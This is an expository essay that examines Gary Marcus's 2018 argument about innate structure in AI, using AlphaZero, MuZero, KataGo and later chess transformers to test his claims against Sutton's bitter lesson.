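# Gary Marcus's "Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence" and the limits of pure learning

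## The 2018 paper and the claim it disputed

*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* is a January 2018 paper by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, about how much an artificial mind should contain before it starts to learn. Marcus used three successive game-playing programs from the AI company DeepMind as his test case: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. DeepMind had reported that the later two reached superhuman play "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus replied that the programs owed much of their success to structure their designers had built in, and that AI would probably need more such structure to reach general intelligence. The paper appeared a few weeks after AlphaZero and extended to machine learning a long-running debate among philosophers and psychologists about innateness in people.

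### Nativism, empiricism and a debate in New York

In that older argument, as Cain draws the distinction in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, a nativist about some body of knowledge holds that it is part of the mind's initial state, or develops from that state without input from the environment. An empiricist holds that people acquire the knowledge from experience, chiefly by learning. The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke gave empiricism its standard picture of the mind as white paper on which experience writes. The best-known modern nativist is the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children could not pick up language as they do unless they were born with a "language acquisition device".

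Nativists and empiricists agree that children learn and that something inborn does the learning. Chomsky's device, for example, is a device for learning. Much of the disagreement is over how specialised the inborn equipment is. Domain-general mechanisms work on many kinds of subject matter, while domain-specific ones serve a single kind, such as language or number. Radical empiricism, in Cain's terms, is the view that domain-general mechanisms working on perception are enough. At the other extreme, some theorists think the mind consists of many task-specific modules, each evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced. Marcus uses "innate" to mean acquired independently of learning. In a machine, this means whatever the designers build in before training starts.

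On 5 October 2017 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a public debate, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, between Marcus and Yann LeCun of NYU and Facebook, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). The organisers described LeCun as believing that general learning mechanisms would matter most, and Marcus as believing that AI systems would stay limited without much more innate, domain-specific machinery. Marcus brought a list of ten candidates for that machinery, including representations of objects and causality. By Marcus's account, the moderator, philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, and LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate and proposed no others.

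That sounds more absolute than what LeCun argued elsewhere. In February 2018 he discussed the same subject at Stanford with the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning. Abigail See (2018), in *Deep learning structure and innate priors*, reports that LeCun called built-in structure a "necessary evil". He thought it necessary for getting today's networks to train, and an evil because any structural assumption will be wrong for some of the data. He maintained that a similar network without the constraints would do just as well after longer training. His most famous invention, the convolutional network, has such an assumption at its core, because it applies the same pattern detector at every position of an image. So LeCun accepted built-in structure as a practical matter but rejected the idea that AI should aim for more of it.

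### How AlphaZero picks a move and learns from it

Two weeks after the New York debate, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The earlier AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had first trained on games by human experts. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and learned by self-play, meaning games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero followed in December. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes applying nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate copy trained for each game.

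AlphaZero has two working parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes in a board position $s$ and puts out two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and $v$ is a number estimating the game's outcome, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The network's adjustable parameters, $\theta$, start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

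The search improves on them. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible continuations and averages how they turn out. For every move $a$ from every position $s$ in the tree, the program keeps a visit count $N$, an average value $Q$, and the probability $P$ that the network gave the move at the outset. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest value of

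$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The first term favours moves that have worked out well so far. The second favours moves that the network likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as the visits mount up. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into $Q$ for every move along the path. Then the next simulation begins. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 of these before each move.

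*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the full AlphaZero paper published by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in December 2018, illustrates AlphaZero's search with a position from a match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero has White and must choose its thirtieth move. During its search, it considers pushing a pawn to c6, but it eventually pushes a different pawn to d5.

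An example with invented numbers shows how a search can switch like this. Suppose that of the first 100 simulations, 70 went to c6, 20 to d5 and 10 elsewhere. The network's initial probabilities were 0.5 for c6 and 0.2 for d5, the average values so far are 0.10 and 0.12, and the constant is 1. Then c6 scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/71, or about 0.17, while d5 scores 0.12 + 0.2 × 10/21, or about 0.22, so the next simulation goes down the d5 branch. If the positions there keep evaluating well, d5 eventually gets more visits than c6. In a match AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so it plays d5, even though the network initially gave c6 the higher probability.

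In a self-play game the same decision also becomes a training example. The program stores the position along with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities that the search derived from its visit counts, and when the game ends it adds the result $z$. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, so in the invented case the network would learn to give d5 more than 0.2 next time. The third keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets. For chess, this loop took about nine hours and used 44 million games, generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

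Search greatly improves play even when the network is fully trained. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's network at 3,055 Elo on its own and 5,185 with search. On the Elo scale, a gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. But the search can follow the game tree only because the program already has the rules, which determine which moves are legal, what position each one leads to and who has won.

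### What DeepMind claimed

DeepMind acknowledged in a qualifying phrase that its programs were given the rules of the game. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, it concluded that a program can outplay any human after training with no human games and "no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules". The paper's title omits that qualification. Silver and Hassabis (2017) also omitted it in a sentence of DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, where they wrote that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The abstract of the AlphaZero preprint includes both the unqualified "tabula rasa" and the qualified "no domain knowledge except the game rules".

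With the clause, the claim is that a program given the rules needs no human games and no handcrafted advice about good play. That was a real advance, because earlier chess engines depended on evaluation features designed by strong players and on many chess-specific tricks. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. Marcus attacked the claim as it reads without the clause, as a claim about learning from nothing.

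He also complained that DeepMind had stated no limits on the scope of its claim. That is true of the conclusion he quotes, but not of the whole paper. In the methods section, Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge AlphaGo Zero uses and describe the approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", meaning games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see everything.

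DeepMind's wording became more precise over time. The 2017 preprint claimed superhuman performance in "many challenging domains", which became "many challenging games" in the abstract of the 2018 version. That change could as easily have come from referees as from Marcus's criticism. The 2018 paper also explains "tabula rasa" as "without domain-specific human knowledge or data". In the accompanying blog post, *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) conceded that AI systems with one highly developed skill often fail on slightly modified tasks. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced a successor in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, where they described AlphaZero as an algorithm "that was supplied with the game rules".

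DeepMind and Marcus meant different things by a blank slate. DeepMind's 2018 definition allows a general-purpose network and a general-purpose search, because neither is knowledge about a particular game, but Marcus counts both as innate.

### Marcus's formula

To do the counting, Marcus treats cognition as a function of four variables:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

The letter $a$ stands for innate algorithms, the procedures a system has from the start, such as tree search or a rule for adjusting a network's parameters. The letter $r$ stands for innate representational formats, the forms in which the system can hold information, such as a tree or a grid. The letter $k$ stands for innate knowledge, such as the fact that a Go position is worth the same after the board is rotated, and $e$ stands for experience, which for AlphaZero means its millions of games. Each of $a$, $r$ and $k$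 can be domain-general or domain-specific.

The formula works as a checklist of what a system had before its first game. Nobody could calculate with it, because Marcus gives no units and does not specify $f$. The boundaries between the variables are also loose. For example, he puts the rules of Go under $r$, where many readers would have expected $k$.

A true blank slate, in these terms, has $k$ and $r$ at zero and $a$ at some extreme minimum, such as a single operation that adjusts weights in response to reward. Experience supplies everything else. Marcus attributes essentially this view to Locke, and he reads LeCun as wanting all three innate terms to approach zero. The philosopher Buckner, however, defends a more moderate empiricism in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* than critics of deep learning usually consider.

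Marcus argues that $a$ has a minimum above zero by appealing to the no-free-lunch theorem, which he credits to a 1996 paper by David Wolpert. Suppose a learner has to work out an unknown yes-or-no rule over eight possible inputs, and it has seen the right answers for six of them. Four rules fit those answers, since each of the two remaining inputs could be "yes" or "no". On each of those inputs, two rules give "yes" and two give "no", so if all four rules are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time. The learner can do better than chance only if it favours some rules over others before seeing the evidence, and only if that preference happens to match the world. Such a preference is a prior, an assumption built into a learning system that steers what it learns from its data. Marcus quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos on the priors in existing methods. Neural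 networks, for example, assume continuity, and methods that reason from stored instances assume that similar cases go together.

The theorem requires some prior but doesn't specify how large or specialised it must be. Marcus's own definition of a blank slate includes one operation for adjusting weights, which is enough to meet the requirement, so LeCun could accept the theorem without changing his position.

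Marcus adds a second limit from a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues, which he takes to show that $r$ can never be zero either. His definition of a true blank slate requires $r = 0$, so if he is right, no learner is a true blank slate, and it is easy to show that AlphaZero isn't one. It is harder to determine how much its designers built in and how closely that material fits the games it plays.

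### How much Marcus asserts

Marcus refers to AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero collectively as "AlphaStar". DeepMind later gave that name to a different program, which plays the video game StarCraft II, so "the AlphaGo family" is less confusing.

Marcus calls these systems a marvel of engineering and "a deeply structured hybrid", in which deep learning works together with older symbolic techniques such as tree search, and he adds that this is close to the kind of design he had been advocating. He objects only to DeepMind's empiricist interpretation of the results. His praise blurs some distinctions, since built-in structure need not involve symbols or be specific to one kind of task. Convolution, for example, is built in but manipulates no symbols, and it works on photographs as well as Go boards.

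Near the end, Marcus divides his case into a negative and a positive argument and ranks them. He misworded the ranking, calling the negative argument "weaker than the stronger argument", but he clarifies in the next paragraph that the positive argument is the weaker one.

Marcus's negative argument is that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than it claimed, and would be unlikely to do as well if it removed the rest. He considers both points indisputable. The first is about existing programs, and anyone could check it against DeepMind's own papers. The second is a forecast that experiments could still prove wrong.

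Marcus argues that DeepMind did better by adding the right structure than it would have done without it, and he extends this argument to AI in general. He acknowledges that he does not know how widely it applies, because to his knowledge nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that would help across many different problems. He writes that whether artificial general intelligence requires machinery like that of humans is "an open empirical question".

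Marcus ends with a modest request, that researchers take nativism more seriously and stop presuming that less built-in structure is better. That advice could still hold even if several items on his list of ten proved unnecessary. It would be much harder to defend if systems with less built-in structure kept overtaking systems with more.

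## Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

Marcus bases his case on two claims: that DeepMind built a great deal into its programs, and that these built-in parts explain much of the programs' success. The second claim is causal, so researchers can test it by removing the parts and seeing how the programs perform without them. They have since done this for most of the parts.

### What DeepMind built in

Marcus names five parts that at least some members of the AlphaGo family had before their first game. The table sorts them into algorithms ($a$), representational formats ($r$) and knowledge ($k$), which are variables in his formula. He doesn't assign convolution to a variable, but $r$ fits best because convolution limits the form in which a network can store patterns.

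| Built-in part | Variable | What it suits | On DeepMind's own list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | $a$ and $r$ | Any game whose moves a program can simulate | No |
| Rules of the game | $r$ | One game | Yes |
| Layout of the board | $r$ | One game | Yes |
| Convolution | $r$ | Grids of any kind, including photographs | In part |
| Rotations and reflections | $a$ and $k$ | Go | No |

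The last column refers to a list of five items of "domain knowledge" in the AlphaZero preprint by Silver and colleagues. One is the match between the network's design and the grid of the board. Two concern the rules, which guide the search and shape the network's input and output. A chess position enters as a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most show where each kind of piece stands now and stood on recent turns, and a few record such things as castling rights. The output has 4,672 slots for moves, arranged by how the pieces travel. The two minor items are the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much randomness goes into exploration, and a maximum length for games.

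Tree search is missing because DeepMind did not count general-purpose methods as domain knowledge. The two sides hardly differ over what the program contained.

Some of the items turned out to matter little. When DeepMind replaced the arranged move slots with a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower and the final result almost identical. AlphaGo Zero had also used rotations and reflections of the Go board to turn every training position into eight. Marcus points out that DeepMind left this out for chess, where pawns only move forward, and he presumes that human knowledge guided the choice. But AlphaZero did without it in all three games, including Go, and still won 60 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The match isn't a clean test, because DeepMind changed other things at the same time. For example, AlphaZero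 updated its network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero had kept each new version only if it won 55% of its games against the old one.

Marcus also says that human knowledge entered through the program's designers. Most of the seventeen people who wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper knew Go well, and one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion. But a designer's knowledge counts as innate only if it reaches the program, and any that did would belong on the list.

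### Buckner's objection

Most empiricists could accept everything in the table. Buckner complains that no empiricist holds the blank-slate view Marcus describes, in which the mind has almost no innate structure. On Buckner's reading, Locke and the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume denied that people are born with ideas but accepted that the mind has general faculties for processing what the senses deliver. Even the behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour through conditioning, had to assume innate drives, senses and reflexes for conditioning to start. The philosophers Laurence and Margolis, whom Buckner cites, worry that if an empiricist must deny all innate structure, "there aren't really any empiricists".

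Buckner would rather have engineers give some systems innate abstract knowledge and others only general capacities for learning it, then compare them on important tasks. For the comparison to be fair, the empiricist's system must be allowed more raw material than Marcus's formula permits.

This seems right, and it narrows the first premise without refuting it. A general search procedure could count as a faculty in Buckner's sense, and perhaps convolution could too, but the rules of chess and an input grid for castling rights could not. AlphaZero still began with exact knowledge of its game's rules and a format made for one board. Marcus notes the irony that this ties AlphaZero to particular innate representations more closely than people are tied to theirs, since people aren't born knowing the rules of Go.

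### The comparison with Atari

For his second premise, Marcus compares the AlphaGo family with an earlier DeepMind system, published in 2015, that learned to play Atari video games. He finds that the Atari system came closer to a blank slate, though it did have convolution. It had no game rules, no tree search, no tricks for multiplying the data of a particular game, and no game-specific representations beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves.

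Marcus then assumes that the unaltered Atari system could not have reached the top level in Go, and infers that AlphaGo plays better partly because of its extra innate structure. The assumption is plausible. He also suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go, saw it fail and did not report the result, but his only ground for this conjecture is that the experiment would have been easy to run.

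Even if the assumption is true, the comparison can't show which part mattered, because the two systems differ in at least four ways. AlphaZero might have needed its search but not its rules, or the reverse.

### Taking out the rules

MuZero, the 2019 successor to AlphaZero, separates these two. Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the tree search but replaced the rules inside it with a model that the program learns. The model consists of three functions, all parts of one neural network:

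$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad\quad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad\quad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns what the program has observed so far, such as the recent board positions, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward $r$ (unrelated to Marcus's $r$). The prediction function $f$ outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

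Suppose the search explores a pawn push to d5. AlphaZero applies the rules of chess to get the exact position that follows. MuZero instead feeds its current hidden state and the move into $g$, then continues the search from the resulting state, which need not resemble a chessboard. In training, MuZero follows real games five moves at a time and adjusts all three functions together so that their forecasts match the search's move probabilities, the rewards and the eventual results.

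MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. The same method beat R2D2, the previous best Atari system, on 42 of 57 games, but it scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where human testers averaged about 4,750 points.

Marcus predicted that removing more human knowledge would hurt performance. MuZero's board-game results contradict that prediction, at least for the game rules used in the search, which were the largest piece of game-specific knowledge in AlphaZero.

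MuZero still had some information about the rules. It considered only legal moves from the current position, although deeper in the search it could try any move. It kept AlphaZero's way of encoding boards, and DeepMind lengthened the chess history from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. It also played its practice games under the real rules, which decided who had won.

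In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested how well MuZero's learned model captures a game. They trained small versions of MuZero with an added decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards followed the real ones closely for a few moves and became blurry by the twentieth. In three Atari games, the decoded images went wrong sooner, especially for small moving objects. MuZero still played well because the search compensated for many of the errors, although very large searches could make its play worse.

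A network may not even need to be given the list of legal moves. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to imitate the chess engine Stockfish on more than 500 million positions, and let it output any move, legal or not. Every move it chose was legal on ordinary test positions, and about 97% were legal on kinds of boards excluded from the training data, such as those with three white queens. The network had learned the rules from examples, though from a vast number of them, all produced by an engine that has the rules built in.

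Marcus also predicted that, to handle both Atari and board games, DeepMind would likely need "a broader set of innate machinery" than either of its systems had used alone. He was right compared with the Atari player, since MuZero adds a tree search and a place for a learned model, but mostly wrong compared with AlphaZero. MuZero has some general machinery that AlphaZero lacked, such as the dynamics function and a way to handle rewards during play, but it dropped the much more specific game rules from the search. DeepMind still adjusted some settings by hand for each type of game and trained a separate network for every game.

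### Taking out the search

Marcus emphasizes tree search. He, Chomsky and the psychologist Steven Pinker had long argued that children need inborn machinery for handling trees in order to learn language, and he calls DeepMind's reliance on trees fresh evidence for that view. The analogy is loose, because a game tree shows possible sequences of moves while a syntax tree groups the words of a sentence. But he was right on the narrower point that DeepMind had not, at the time, mastered these games without search.

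Search still makes a large difference in Go, where it added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the network of KataGo, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, at the level of a weak professional without search, and finds it superhuman only beyond 128 simulations per move. According to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), QZero, a newer program that takes its moves straight from its network, settled at a rank of 5 dan. This is an Elo rating of about 2,000 to 2,100, well below that of AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

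Chess networks get further on their own. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to estimate the chance of winning after a given move. It scores every legal move and picks the best, without looking further ahead. On the website Lichess, it reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this rating, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

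The network was weaker against other programs, with a Lichess rating of 2,299. In the researchers' own tournament, it beat AlphaZero's network without search but not the full program:

| Player | Search during play? | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | No | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero, values only | No | 1,992 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | No | 2,299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, values only | No | 2,418 |
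| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 |

All of the network's skill comes indirectly from search, because it learned from 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish 16, which searches. It also needed help during play. When several moves all looked completely winning, the network tended to switch between them, so the researchers let Stockfish choose. The experiment shows that a network can learn much of what a search finds, but not that a program could get this good without search at any stage of its development.

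The same goes for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that recreated AlphaZero and learns from self-play games with search. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyzed the computation inside its current network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They found components that track where a bishop can go or where the enemy queen threatens mate, and that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position, White could checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. A search one move deep, with the rules available, would have found the mate.

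Search also helps a program in unfamiliar positions. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained fell behind searching engines at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position. The strongest chess programs, including Stockfish and Leela, still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites computer-chess ratings from April 2026 of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela.

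Search even helped in Atari, where Marcus thought it had little value. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero on *Ms. Pac-Man* without search, using a standard method that learns the value of each action directly. This version learned more slowly than the one with search and ended with a much lower score.

The second premise therefore holds up well for search. But it supports only a fairly mild nativism, because tree search contains no knowledge of any particular game, and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton counts it as a general method.

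### Replacing convolution

Marcus's boldest prediction is in a footnote, where he wrote that he would be "astonished" if DeepMind could match its Go results in comparable training time without convolution "or something doing similar work". The work he meant was recognising the same pattern wherever it appears on the board.

Nothing here tests that bet directly, but chess comes close. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, replaced convolution with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It treats the 64 squares as 64 separate items and lets each one draw information from any other. Their small version scored 2,105 Elo without search, against 1,620 for AlphaZero's network, and used an eighth of the computation per position. (Ruoss and colleagues rate the same AlphaZero network higher, at 1,777, but that is still far behind.)

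A transformer has no built-in information about where the squares are, so its designers have to add a position encoding. Monroe and Chalmers compared three. The simplest attaches a learned label to each square, and the network has to learn the board's geometry from there. The most expressive learns a set of numbers describing how each pair of squares is related, so that a bishop's square can connect to a distant one on the same diagonal. The network predicted moves correctly 57.4% of the time with the simplest encoding and 59.3% with the most expressive. For comparison, doubling the size of the network adds about 1.5 points.

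To some extent this is "something doing similar work", because a transformer also applies the same learned weights to every square. Unlike convolution, though, it does not assume that neighbouring squares matter most. Many of the trained network's connections followed the moves of particular pieces, a geometry it had learned. Ruoss and colleagues built in still less. Their network reads the position as a string of 77 characters, with no grid, and it needed about 427 billion operations per move to reach 2,299. The largest model of Monroe and Chalmers, choosing moves in the same way, reached 2,385 with 256 billion. The two learned from different data, so the gap can't be attributed to the encoding alone.

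These results suggest that chess doesn't require convolution, but they are weaker evidence about Go. DeepMind had noted that convolution suits Go better, because Go's rules are the same all over the board and depend on adjacent points, whereas a queen can cross a chessboard in one move. The transformer also had an easier start than AlphaZero, because it trained on existing games that an older network had played with search. Marcus could still be right about Go, though his escape clause makes the bet hard to lose.

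### What knowledge of Go is worth

KataGo offers the best measurement of how much game-specific knowledge helps. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) started from AlphaZero's method, with random play and no human games, and then added some knowledge of Go. The additions included input features and optimisations specific to the game, and extra training to predict who will own each point of the board at the end and by how much the winner will win.

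These predictions help because a game's result alone carries so little information. Suppose a program loses a long game after misjudging one corner. The loss doesn't show which of the network's judgements was wrong, but a record of who ended up owning each point locates the error in that corner.

Wu then removed the additions one at a time. Training took 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength without the game-specific features and optimisations, and 1.65 times as long without the ownership and score predictions. If the two effects multiply, knowledge of Go made learning roughly two and a half times faster. This speedup was worthwhile and lasted well beyond the beginner stage, but it is small compared with KataGo's total advantage. KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, and Wu attributes much of the gain to improvements that aren't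 specific to Go. One of them gives the network a summary of the whole board, which convolution has trouble providing because it covers only a small area at a time.

This evidence suggests that knowledge of Go speeds up learning. AlphaZero became superhuman without these features, so Marcus's premise is much weaker for this kind of knowledge than for search.

KataGo also removed a limitation that Marcus had stressed. He wrote that people can play on a board of a different size without starting again, and that the AlphaGo family could not. He was right about DeepMind's programs and most of the copies, which had one board size fixed in their code. Wu varied the board size from 9×9 to 19×19 during training, along with some of the rules, and a single network learned to play them all. Because the network had practised on a range of sizes, this falls short of a person's ability to play on an unfamiliar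 board. But Wu achieved this flexibility by building in less about the board and letting the program learn from more varied games.

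## Does general intelligence need more built-in structure?

Marcus's larger question is whether a machine with general intelligence would need much more built-in structure than AlphaZero had. He argues that we can't draw conclusions about other tasks from success at one class of games, such as Go and chess. Different tasks, he says, seem to call for different primitives (basic elements from which a system builds its other abilities), and people and animals start life with many of them. He concludes that AI researchers should look for the right primitives instead of assuming that fewer is better.

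### From Go to other problems

Marcus accepts that AlphaZero's machinery may well handle other two-player, zero-sum games with no chance or hidden information. He expects it to work less well the further a task is from such games. In *Civilization*, for instance, players design transport networks and choose between armies and farms without knowing what their rivals are doing. *Diplomacy* requires players to form coalitions, which takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Even for poker, which is closer to chess, the 2017 program DeepStack needed a different though related set of built-in structures.

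This is a sound warning against generalising from Go. Marcus goes further when he suggests that many types of task will have "their own innate requirements", such as tree search for board games, operations on syntax trees for language, geometry for three-dimensional scenes and theory of mind for coalitions. But an ability that a task requires can be learned. Marcus himself thinks people probably learn to look ahead in games by combining what they know about time, causes, other people's intentions, and costs and benefits. If so, a good player needs some kind of tree search but doesn't have to start with it. MuZero is also evidence against the need for separate machinery for every task, since one method covered both Atari and board games.

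### The list of ten

The list Marcus brought to the New York debate combined the computational primitives from his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, with conceptual ones from Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist who studies what infants know.

| Item on the list | What it means |
|---|---|
| Representations of objects | Treating a scene as separate things, not as patches of colour |
| Structured, algebraic representations | Building complex ideas from parts, so that "dog bites man" differs from "man bites dog" |
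| Operations over variables | Applying a rule to whatever fills a slot, as doubling works on any number |
| A type-token distinction | Telling a kind of thing, such as cups, from one particular cup |
| Sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals | Keeping track of what is where, how it moves and whether it is still the same thing |
| Affordances of objects | Seeing what an object lets you do, such as sit on it |
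| Spatiotemporal contiguity | Expecting things to follow unbroken paths through space and time |
| Causality | Telling what brings about an event from what merely accompanies it |
| Translational invariance | Recognising a pattern wherever it appears, as convolution does |
| Capacity for cost-benefit analysis | Weighing what an action would gain against what it would cost |

Marcus later called the absence of time from his list a "glaring omission", and thought that inferring others' intentions perhaps belonged there too. He doesn't know how long the list should be. Pinker's list of candidates for the human mind is much longer and includes fear, food, kinship and mating, some of which Marcus considers irrelevant to a machine. Spelke prefers a short list of about six systems of core knowledge. She expects few others, because the more systems an infant had, the more information it would need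 to decide which one to use.

The ten items on Marcus's list differ in kind. Operations over variables are symbolic and useful for almost any subject. Representations of objects are more specialised, but they need not involve symbols. Translational invariance was already standard in 2017, thanks largely to LeCun. A researcher could therefore accept half the list without being a strong nativist. Another could think that a machine needs nearly everything on the list but can learn it. Marcus notes that Brenden Lake and colleagues recommended similar starting points for AI in 2016 but deliberately took no position on whether they should be innate.

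Marcus contrasts two ways of deciding what to build into an AI system. DeepMind built something that worked and then kept removing innate parts. The other way is to start from what psychologists know about adults and children and build in what that suggests. Marcus thinks both have merit but that AI researchers had come to rely far too heavily on removal. Removing parts shows only which ones are unnecessary for the tasks tested, and a smaller set isn't automatically better. Studying people shows what human minds contain, but a machine might reach the same abilities by a different route.

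### What infants and animals start with

Marcus's biological evidence begins with brain development, in which more than 90% of our genes are active. The brain's basic structure forms even when nerve cells can't pass signals to one another, and these signals are the main way that experience reaches the brain. The behavioural evidence is more relevant to AI. Newborns can distinguish speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and the womb probably lets through too little detail for them to have learned the difference there. Late-term fetuses respond differently to upright and upside-down faces. Infants can track objects and reason about them to some extent, and Spelke has argued that it is hard to see how learning by association could produce an idea as abstract as an object. Many animals walk within moments of birth, and newborn chicks appear to recognise faces.

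Few empiricists would object to most of this, and certainly not moderates such as Buckner. Marcus concedes that nobody knows how much of this equipment is domain-specific and how much is general, but he is satisfied that there is plenty of it and turns to machines.

That move is the weakest part of the argument, partly because of Marcus's explanation of why evolution builds things in. A baby ibex on a cliff is better off with a few good priors than with a flexible system that has to learn from falls. A robot could likewise learn to walk, but there are advantages to building it already able to walk. These are reasons to build in an ability when experience is scarce or dangerous. AlphaZero could play millions of practice games, and losing them did it no harm. The comparison with animals is therefore a better argument for built-in structure in robots than in programs that can practise safely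 and extensively.

### LeCun, Manning and the supply of data

LeCun and Manning disagreed on the same issue in their Stanford discussion. Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data, and at a higher level of abstraction. Language is recursive, with phrases inside phrases, so he wanted the networks that process it to be recursive too. But See reports that he admitted the right assumptions are hard to find in practice and that such networks had had mixed success. He also complained that abundant data and computation had "perverted the field" of computational linguistics by letting researchers succeed with simple, inefficient systems.

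LeCun considered built-in structure a necessary evil. He expected better unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to make existing designs obsolete, and he guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years. He pointed out that the brain has no built-in convolution, yet learns to detect edges much as a convolutional network does.

Marcus found a passage from 1989 in which LeCun wrote that generalisation improves "as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up". This is compatible with LeCun's later position, because data and computation were scarce in 1989, and built-in knowledge is most valuable when they are. LeCun's later claim is about what a network can achieve after enough training, while Manning's is mostly about how much training it takes, so both could be right. A machine might eventually understand objects without an innate idea of an object, but still need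 one to understand them as quickly as a baby does.

### The bitter lesson and the replies to it

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the best-known case against building knowledge into AI systems. Sutton argues that, throughout 70 years of AI, researchers have repeatedly put their own knowledge into systems, which helped for a while. Progress then leveled off, and general methods that used far more computation overtook those systems. In chess, massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-coded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation, which eventually favors methods that can use more of it.

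Sutton then says that researchers should stop trying to build in simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. Each of these closely resembles something on Marcus's list or among his later additions. Sutton argues that the world is endlessly complex, so a system should contain only the methods for discovering that complexity.

AlphaZero supports both Marcus's and Sutton's positions because they classify its search differently. Marcus counts tree search as innate machinery, while Sutton counts search and learning as the two general methods that scale with computation. Results in Go can't decide between them, because both agree that the program needed search and disagree only about what to call it. Their more substantive disagreement is about whether to build in ways of representing objects, space and other agents, which AlphaZero never had to deal with.

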